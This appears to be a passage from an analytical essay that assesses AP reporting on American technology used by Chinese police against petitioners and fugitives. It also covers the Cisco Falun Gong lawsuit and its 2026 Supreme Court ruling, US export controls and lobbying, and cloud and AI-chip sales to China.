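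The family turned to petitioning the central government. In July 2024 Yang Guoliang's wife took a letter for Xi Jinping to the leadership compound in Beijing, where men in black tackled her. She spent more than a month in jail, and in October she and her younger daughter disappeared into detention. The Associated Press' *Lawmakers and activists call for action after AP reveals US tech role* (2025) reported that both women received prison sentences of more than a year in September 2025. Its source was the elder daughter, Yang Caiying, who lives in Japan.

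Maintenance contracts from 2025 show that servers, switches and drives from IBM, Dell, HP, Cisco and Seagate were still part of the police systems used against the family. Kang adds that Intel and Nvidia chips processed the data, and that Oracle and VMware software ran the database. These contracts do not show that the manufacturers were still selling to the police.

The contracts support a narrower claim than Kang's statement that the Yangs are "still trapped by U.S. technology". American products store and process the police records that help officers find the family, but the AP does not trace any particular interception to a specific product or identify the maker of the dozen or more cameras around the house. Much of what happened to the Yangs, including the beatings and the police following the father, was done by people rather than software.

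### The pursuit of Li Chuanliang

As a state accountant in Jixi, a city in China's far northeast, Li Chuanliang approved contracts for American technology that the government used to track businesses and officials, and that police later used against him. He became vice mayor, reported the local party boss for corruption in 2013, and left government after his boss's arrest. In 2020, while he was recovering from cancer in South Korea, a friend warned him not to come home. He fled to the United States and applied for asylum.

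Chinese authorities accuse Li of corruption involving about $435 million. He denies the criminal charges, though he and his lawyers do not deny conflicts of interest. Kang reports that police have detained more than 40 of his friends, relatives and associates, including his pregnant daughter, and that three associates died in detention. Police used facial recognition to find cab drivers who had driven his contacts.

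One of the agencies pursuing him is the Economic Crime Investigation Bureau, the police division that hunts corruption suspects at home and abroad. Procurement records show that the bureau bought Oracle and Microsoft software, and according to IBM's internal slides, IBM sold it i2. In another slideshow, apparently from 2018, IBM pitched i2 to police as a way to flag officials by the value of their own and their families' assets. Landasoft sold its copy of i2 to the party commissions that investigate officials, and a leaked version has a button labelled "associated persons management".

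This is good evidence that the bureau had American tools suited to finding a fugitive through his family, but weaker evidence that those tools found Li's family, because Kang does not report a search record or an officer's account of using them in this case. Kang also does not name the supplier of the facial recognition. IBM said it had "robust processes" for responsible use and had sold its i2 division in 2022. Oracle declined to comment and Microsoft did not respond. According to Kang, none of the sales violated US sanctions.

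### The C4ADS studies and the Chinese replacements

C4ADS, a research group in Washington, published two studies of Chinese government records in 2026, both by its analyst Mishel Kondi. The studies offer a partial check on the AP's account of what the authorities buy now.

In *Hardwired Repression*, published in May, Kondi (2026) reviewed about 420,000 projects approved in Xinjiang and picked out those that mentioned data centres. In documents from 2024 and 2025, Intel processors appear across the data centre projects. Some projects require compatibility with Nvidia and AMD products, and others rely on Dell, HP, Microsoft, Cisco or VMware. Kondi concludes that this reinforces the AP's findings, and the list of companies is very similar to the AP's. But the projects also serve schools, hospitals and other civilian bodies, so they are not a record of police purchases. A requirement that new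 equipment work with VMware may also mean only that VMware is already installed.

One of Kondi's case studies covers a vocational school run by the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organisation under US sanctions. In October 2024 the school contracted for a surveillance system costing about $113,000. Fifteen facial recognition terminals control the cafeteria and building entrances, and the system sends staff a photograph when a student breaks curfew. The terminals are from Hikvision, a Chinese company, although the summary from C4ADS (2026) lists facial recognition hardware among the system's American technology. The American parts are Intel processors and Nvidia or AMD graphics cards sold mainly for gaming, one of them for a video-editing machine. Anyone could have bought these components without the manufacturers knowing.

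Kondi also found a growing preference for Chinese brands such as Huawei, H3C, Inspur and Tencent Cloud. Some projects require domestic products, including Kylin, a Chinese alternative to Windows. The engineers who told the AP that foreign software was irreplaceable were describing Xinjiang around the time of the crackdown. By 2024 officials were replacing some of that software, while still asking for compatibility with the rest.

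The second study, published in September 2026, deals more directly with police purchases. Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*, give the size of its dataset as 346,298 procurement records from Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, although the regional figures they list add up to 900 more. C4ADS searched the records for 165 surveillance terms and flagged contracts that contained at least two. Introvigne (2026) reports in *The Paper Trail of Repression* that this flagged 368 contracts in Xinjiang, 55 of which listed a police bureau as the buyer. The three leading suppliers were all Chinese: Xinjiang Zhixiang Technology with 14 contracts, China Mobile's local branch with 10, and CCS Public Information Industry with seven.

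These counts may overstate the dominance of Chinese firms, because the supplier named in a contract is often a distributor. A camera system from a Chinese seller can contain an Intel chip or a Seagate drive. Foreign companies also still win some contracts directly. A subsidiary of the French company Thales received more than $10 million in 2021 and 2023 for fingerprint and palm-print systems for the Hong Kong police.

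Kondi (2026) broadly agrees with the AP's history in *Monitoring the Frontier*, writing that China built its surveillance capacity by "leveraging Western technology and partnerships" and now has a large industry of its own. This is milder than the AP's "designed and built". The Xinjiang records can't be used to tell which description is more accurate, because they begin in September 2020, more than a decade after the Huadi blueprints and after the region's police had built the system behind the mass detentions.

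## Cisco, export controls and the US government's part

Cisco, a California company that makes network equipment, is the only supplier in the AP series whose dealings with Chinese police led to a US Supreme Court case. Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement founded in China in 1992, sued the company. The Chinese government banned the movement in 1999, after thousands of members held a silent protest at the leadership compound in Beijing.

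### Cisco's presentations about Falun Gong

Two Cisco presentations are central to the evidence. The first became public in May 2008, about six years after Cisco staff produced it. According to Mark's *Cisco Denies China Censorship Complicity* (2008), it ran to 90 pages and was the key evidence at a Senate hearing that month. One slide described the Chinese government's efforts to suppress Falun Gong and "other hostile elements" through the Golden Shield. The next, headed "Cisco Opportunity", listed planning, construction, technical training and maintenance. The Benton Institute's *Cisco File Raises Censorship Concerns* (2008) noted that Cisco confirmed the presentation was authentic.

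The AP reviewed a copy of the second presentation, which dates from 2008. Kang reports that in it Cisco said its products could identify over 90 per cent of Falun Gong material on the web. Sherman (2026), in *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco's technology helped China persecute Falun Gong*, adds that other presentations described such material as a "threat" and show that Cisco built out a national information system to track believers. That last point would be the most serious, but the AP does not name the system or specify what Cisco supplied for it.

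Cisco blamed the older slides on a low-level engineer in China. Mark Chandler, then a senior vice president, said he was "appalled" by the line about hostile elements and that the slide merely listed the Chinese government's goals. He also said Cisco's filtering tools were the same worldwide and that the company did not customise them to help governments block information.

A junior employee's bad judgement could explain one slide in a long presentation, but this is less convincing because a second presentation, made years later, included an offer to find the same group's material. Chandler's point about standard products is stronger. An ordinary web filter can find Falun Gong pages if its operator supplies the right addresses or keywords, so the 90 per cent figure doesn't prove that Cisco built anything special, and a salesman may have exaggerated it. The figure does show that people at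 Cisco knew what the buyer wanted to find. According to the leaked Huadi ledger, Chinese police bought Cisco products for the Golden Shield, but these could have been standard equipment.

Cisco told the AP that it is committed to human rights. In February 2025 Katie Shay, then a lawyer for the company, told a human rights conference that companies had a responsibility to understand how customers might misuse their technology. She also said that Cisco disputed the allegations of its involvement.

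### The lawsuit, 2011 to 2026

The Human Rights Law Foundation, a non-profit in Washington, sued Cisco on behalf of Falun Gong members in May 2011. The Taipei Times (2011) reported that the suit named several executives, including chief executive John Chambers, and that the plaintiffs asked for damages and a court order to stop the alleged conduct.

The plaintiffs' complaint, which appears in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2026), accuses Cisco of going beyond selling routers and developing "solutions" that were "specially tailored" to the campaign against Falun Gong. When the plaintiffs amended the complaint, they cited a Cisco marketing presentation as new evidence of customisation, according to CorpWatch's *Group Says It Has New Evidence of Cisco's Misdeeds in China*.

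The plaintiffs say Chinese engineers lacked the skill to build such a system, so the Communist Party invited American companies to propose designs and chose Cisco to submit them in 2001. They say engineers in San Jose then helped create software that identified individual believers from patterns of internet activity. Officials allegedly used the stored information, including details about relatives, to force people to renounce their faith. If this is right, Cisco's role was closer to IBM's work with Huadi than to the sale of a standard product.

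A judge dismissed the case in 2014, finding that the alleged conduct had too little connection to the United States. It then stalled for years while the Supreme Court narrowed the law in other cases. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court in San Francisco, revived it. Reuters' *U.S. Supreme Court ends suit alleging Cisco helped China pursue Falun Gong* (2026) quotes the appeals court's finding that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Cisco provided "essential technical assistance" while aware that torture and arbitrary detention were substantially likely to follow.

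One of the appeals judges, Morgan Christen, disagreed in part. She pointed out that the plaintiffs could not win without showing that the Communist Party and the Ministry of Public Security had violated international law, and she feared the effect on relations with China. Six judges dissented when the Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case. At the Supreme Court, the Trump administration sided with Cisco.

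The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which filed a brief on Cisco's side, says the sales to Chinese law enforcement were lawful under Commerce Department regulations. It also overstates the Ninth Circuit's ruling by writing that Cisco must "stand trial". The court only allowed the case to move towards discovery, in which each side has to hand over evidence. The case never reached discovery, so nobody has checked Cisco's records to test the plaintiffs' claim that it customised its technology.

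### What the Supreme Court decided

The case depended on two statutes. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets federal courts hear civil suits by foreigners over wrongs that violate "the law of nations", but its text does not create a right to sue for any particular wrong. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court left judges limited room to create such rights. A plaintiff first had to point to a clearly defined and widely accepted rule of international law. The judge then had to decide whether it was prudent to allow the suit when Congress had not done so.

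On 23 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court removed that discretion by six votes to three in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026). Justice Amy Coney Barrett reasoned for the majority that only Congress should create rights to sue, particularly where a suit may affect foreign policy. She concluded that if a court cannot create a right to sue over the main violation, it cannot hold anyone liable for aiding that violation either. The majority left in place three kinds of claim that lawyers already recognised in the eighteenth century: piracy, offences against ambassadors and violations of safe conduct. The ruling was broader than Cisco needed, since the company's main argument concerned only those who assist.

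The Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 creates a right to sue a person who "subjects" another to torture. One plaintiff, a US citizen, had sued two Cisco executives under it. The Supreme Court held 8–1, with Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissenting, that "subjects" does not cover people who merely help a torturer.

None of the justices decided whether Cisco had done what the plaintiffs said. When a defendant asks for a case to be thrown out at the start, judges assume that the facts in the complaint are true and ask whether the law would then allow the suit. Sotomayor's dissent retells the plaintiffs' account at length on that assumption, so it is not independent evidence that the account is true. At the April hearing, she said that Cisco "knew that those people will be tortured". Cisco's lawyer, Kannon Shanmugam, replied that the company "vigorously disputes those allegations" (Sherman, 2026,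 *Supreme Court hears case on Cisco's alleged role in China's persecution*).

David Scheffer, who had joined a brief for the plaintiffs, objected in the Council on Foreign Relations article *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* that the justices could have sent the case back for lower courts to examine the evidence. He is right that they could have, and the public would have learned far more about Cisco that way than it did from the ruling.

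The decision also affects people with no connection to Cisco. Wang (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Narrows Human Rights Litigation Options*, recalls that in 2000 the group Human Rights in China helped Zhou Fengsuo, a student leader at Tiananmen, to sue the Chinese politician Li Peng under both statutes. A torture victim can still use the 1991 act to sue an official who ordered the torture, but a Uyghur or a Chinese petitioner can no longer use either law to sue an American supplier for helping the police. Barrett wrote that the "political branches" may well provide redress, which for future sales means Congress and the officials who write export controls.

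### What export law covered

After the Tiananmen massacre, the United States restricted exports of "crime control and detection" equipment to China. The controls largely stopped sales of helmets, shields, batons and restraints. Burke, Kang and Tau (2025) report in *The U.S. keeps warning about China's surveillance tech threat*, the AP's October story, that regulators warned sex shops against shipping novelty gold handcuffs to China while broadly permitting sales of routers, servers and software to Chinese police. The controls also left out security cameras, hard drives made for surveillance, and facial recognition.

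Fingerprint recognition systems were among the few advanced technologies on the list, but American companies could still sell equipment that processed, stored and compared fingerprints. That distinction may explain why IBM worded its denial about the national fingerprint database so narrowly.

In 2019 and 2020 the first Trump administration sanctioned some Chinese officials and surveillance firms over the abuses in Xinjiang, and sales slowed but continued. The United States also curbed exports of mapping software to China in 2020, though the Associated Press describes those limits as narrow.

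The companies may well be right that they complied with export controls, but that answers only part of the AP's criticism. Four practising lawyers told the AP that sales like those it had found could go against at least the spirit of the export laws of the time, if not the letter. The companies denied this. A company cannot be fined for violating only the spirit of a law, and the AP does not name the lawyers or link their opinion to a particular sale.

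Raj Bhala, a University of Kansas specialist in international trade law, placed the issues in "the kind of gray area that we put in exams" and raised concerns about possible violations. "But I really stress 'possible,'" he said, adding that he would need more facts and was not speaking about any one company. Neither the main September story nor the October story cites a penalty against an American supplier for the sales it describes. The evidence that the law had large gaps is much stronger than the evidence that the companies broke it.

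### The Commerce Department's help to sellers

According to Burke and colleagues, five administrations allowed, and at times helped, American firms to sell technology to Chinese police, government agencies and surveillance companies. The reporters drew on records requests, archived government webpages, congressional testimony, lobbying disclosures and dozens of interviews.

The archived pages are the best evidence that the US government actively helped American vendors. The US Commercial Service, the part of the Commerce Department that promotes exports, spent more than a decade connecting vendors with Chinese security agencies and officials, partly through a matchmaking service called Gold Key. In 2004 the Commercial Service invited companies to show their products at a Chinese security exposition, and it later promoted police trade shows, including some that featured "biological identification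 technologies".

In 2007 the department offered a $35 webinar on selling to the Chinese security market. Jeanette Chu, who helped give it while working at the US embassy in Beijing, recalled sometimes asking herself about each item's "scary potential". In 2010 the Commercial Service advertised a chance to sell equipment to China's central government for a city-wide system of security, surveillance and alarms. The same year, the US ambassador, Jon Huntsman, led a business mission to Xinjiang, where the authorities had arrested thousands of Uyghurs after the 2009 riots.

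The AP also obtained a 2015 State Department draft plan for "smart city" cooperation. It proposed joint research with China on crime and "urban security", with companies such as IBM taking part. The plan is weaker evidence, because a draft may never take effect.

The archived pages show that the US government promoted sales to Chinese police. The AP does not trace a Gold Key meeting or a trade show to a police contract, so it is unclear how much this help increased sales. The examples of active promotion also come mostly from the Bush and Obama years. References to working with Chinese police eventually disappeared from the Commerce Department's annual reports for industry, and the case against later administrations rests more on what they permitted. Still, the promotion makes it harder for the US government to treat the trade as something companies did without its knowledge. A firm that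 met police buyers at an event the government had advertised had some reason to think the business was acceptable.

### Bills and draft rules that failed

Members of Congress and officials tried repeatedly to close the gaps. Burke and colleagues list these attempts:

| Year | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Global Online Freedom Act, a bill to curtail American companies' part in Chinese surveillance | Failed |
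| 2007, 2009, 2011, 2013 | Further bills to close the gap in the post-Tiananmen rules | Failed |
| 2008 | Commerce Department request for comments on controlling biometric devices and integrated security systems | Time ran out before the next administration |
| 2014 and 2015 | Tighter controls on surveillance products | Mostly fell through |
| 2016 | Draft rule on certain surveillance equipment | Colleagues of the official who drafted it called it too complicated |
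| 2024 | Proposed limits on facial recognition exports and on sales to more military, police and intelligence buyers | Stalled after industry objections |
| September 2024 to September 2025 | Four attempts in Congress to stop China renting restricted AI chips through cloud services | Failed |

The AP found that technology and telecom companies and their trade associations spent hundreds of millions of dollars over two decades on lobbyists whose filings listed key bills affecting trade with China. Those filings also listed other issues and did not break down the quarterly total by bill, so the amount spent on China-related exports was lower, perhaps much lower. The AP also found that over 100 lobbyists tried to weigh in on the cloud proposals specifically.

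Lobbying probably contributed to several of these failures, but the AP's own examples include other causes. The 2008 attempt ran out of time, and officials inside the government objected to the 2016 draft. Even without lobbying, it is hard to write a rule that covers surveillance but not ordinary commerce.

### The dual-use argument

The best defence of the trade starts with that difficulty. Eric Hirschhorn, who ran the export control office under President Obama, said that a person can use a computer to type an order or a love note. He asked whether the United States should refuse to sell computers to China because one in 10,000 might store data about a dissident. Kevin Wolf, who drafted the 2016 rule, had wanted to restrict surveillance equipment but found that it was largely everyday cameras and software. He estimated that 99 per cent of their uses were harmless and said that a ban on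 cameras that can read faces would "blow up international trade".

Both men have worked for the industry. Before he took the job, Hirschhorn represented a trade group that lobbied for technology exporters, and Wolf is now a compliance attorney for companies. But their argument doesn't depend on their motives, and it deserves particular weight coming from Wolf, who tried to write the restriction himself.

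Companies also argue that a ban would give the market to competitors. Nvidia said that continuing to keep American computing out of commercial markets "only benefits foreign competition", and technology firms argue that restrictions push China to develop its own supply. The US Chamber of Commerce objected to the 2024 proposal, saying exporters would probably lose customers who posed no security or human rights concern.

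Hirschhorn's example is a good argument against banning computer sales to China, but most of the AP's criticism concerns a much smaller group of buyers. A rule can restrict sales to police without affecting shops, banks and hospitals. The fact that most hard drives are harmless also doesn't excuse a company that advertised one for controlling "key persons". Cases are harder when police bought through a reseller, or when a Chinese firm put an American chip inside its own camera. The American manufacturer may not know the final buyer in these cases, and a rule based on the buyer would be easy to evade.

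How easily Chinese products could replace American ones depends on the date. Officials in Xinjiang have been replacing some American products with Chinese ones, so a ban today would probably hinder the police less than it once would have. Around the time of the mass detentions, however, engineers considered the foreign software irreplaceable. If the US had restricted sales to police in 2009, Chinese companies would have had much less to offer as a replacement.

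Chris Smith, the New Jersey Republican who introduced the 2006 bill, said the United States has been "naive or complicit in the extreme". He compared the trade with IBM's sale of computing equipment to Nazi Germany. IBM said the claim that it knowingly collaborated with the Nazis was "false and has been rejected by credible historians". Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, blamed much of the lack of progress on the companies' "big wallet". Zhou Fengsuo, who became a US citizen and asked Congress in 2024 to investigate the companies, told the AP that profit had silenced or delayed the debate and called the outcome "a strategic failure".

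These criticisms explain why Congress might have failed to act, but they do not solve Wolf's drafting problem. They are more persuasive about sales to known police buyers, which a fairly simple rule could have covered, than about components that pass through several intermediaries.

### Rented computing and Nvidia's H20

US rules restrict the export of the most powerful AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same computing power through cloud services from Microsoft or Amazon data centres overseas. According to procurement bids that the AP found, SDIC Contech, a state-owned technology company, sought data analysis services from both providers. The government-backed Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute sought $280,000 worth of access to OpenAI models through Microsoft's cloud. The bids are evidence of demand, but they do not establish that any sale took place. OpenAI said that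 it does not support access to its services from China.

The AP also reports that Hikvision and Dahua, both under US sanctions, use Amazon's cloud to offer networked surveillance outside China. Its source is marketing material on the companies' websites. Hikvision wrote in 2025 that customers could also run its video platform on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft denied providing services to Hikvision, and Amazon did not answer on the record. These examples show how sanctioned firms still benefit from American services, but they add little to the case about policing inside China because the customers are private companies abroad.

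Microsoft and Amazon have also advertised cloud storage for surveillance footage to Chinese customers. The four failed attempts in Congress concerned rented AI chips, so ordinary storage would probably have remained available even if one had succeeded.

In August 2025 President Trump announced a deal that lifted controls on direct sales to China of certain advanced chips from Nvidia and AMD, including Nvidia's H20 AI chip, in exchange for 15 per cent of the revenue. Twenty former US officials and national security experts had objected in a letter in late July that H20 chips would reach China's military and intelligence services whoever the buyer was. Nvidia said it had not designed the H20 for police surveillance. The AP does not trace an H20 to a Chinese police system, so the letter is a warning about future use. But the deal gave the US government a direct financial interest in exports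 it regulates. The same month, Trump announced that the government had taken a 10 per cent stake in Intel, which the company described as passive.

### The response in Congress

The September stories led members of both parties to criticize the companies. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, told the AP that he wanted to summon technology companies to explain how customers used their exports. Because such firms rarely cooperated, he said, "I think eventually we're going to have to subpoena these people." Newsday, which carried the AP's follow-up, also quotes John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, who wanted companies to help Congress write new restrictions on technology that enables oppression. It quotes Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate banking committee, as calling for "robust export controls".

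The International Campaign for Tibet and the World Uyghur Congress asked more simply that American companies stop supplying China's security services. Yang Caiying, whose mother and sister had been imprisoned because of the family's petitioning, began collecting signatures in Japan for a US ban on sales to Chinese police. Such a ban would avoid Hirschhorn's objection about ordinary computers, but to stop sales through resellers it would also have to require manufacturers to identify the final buyer.
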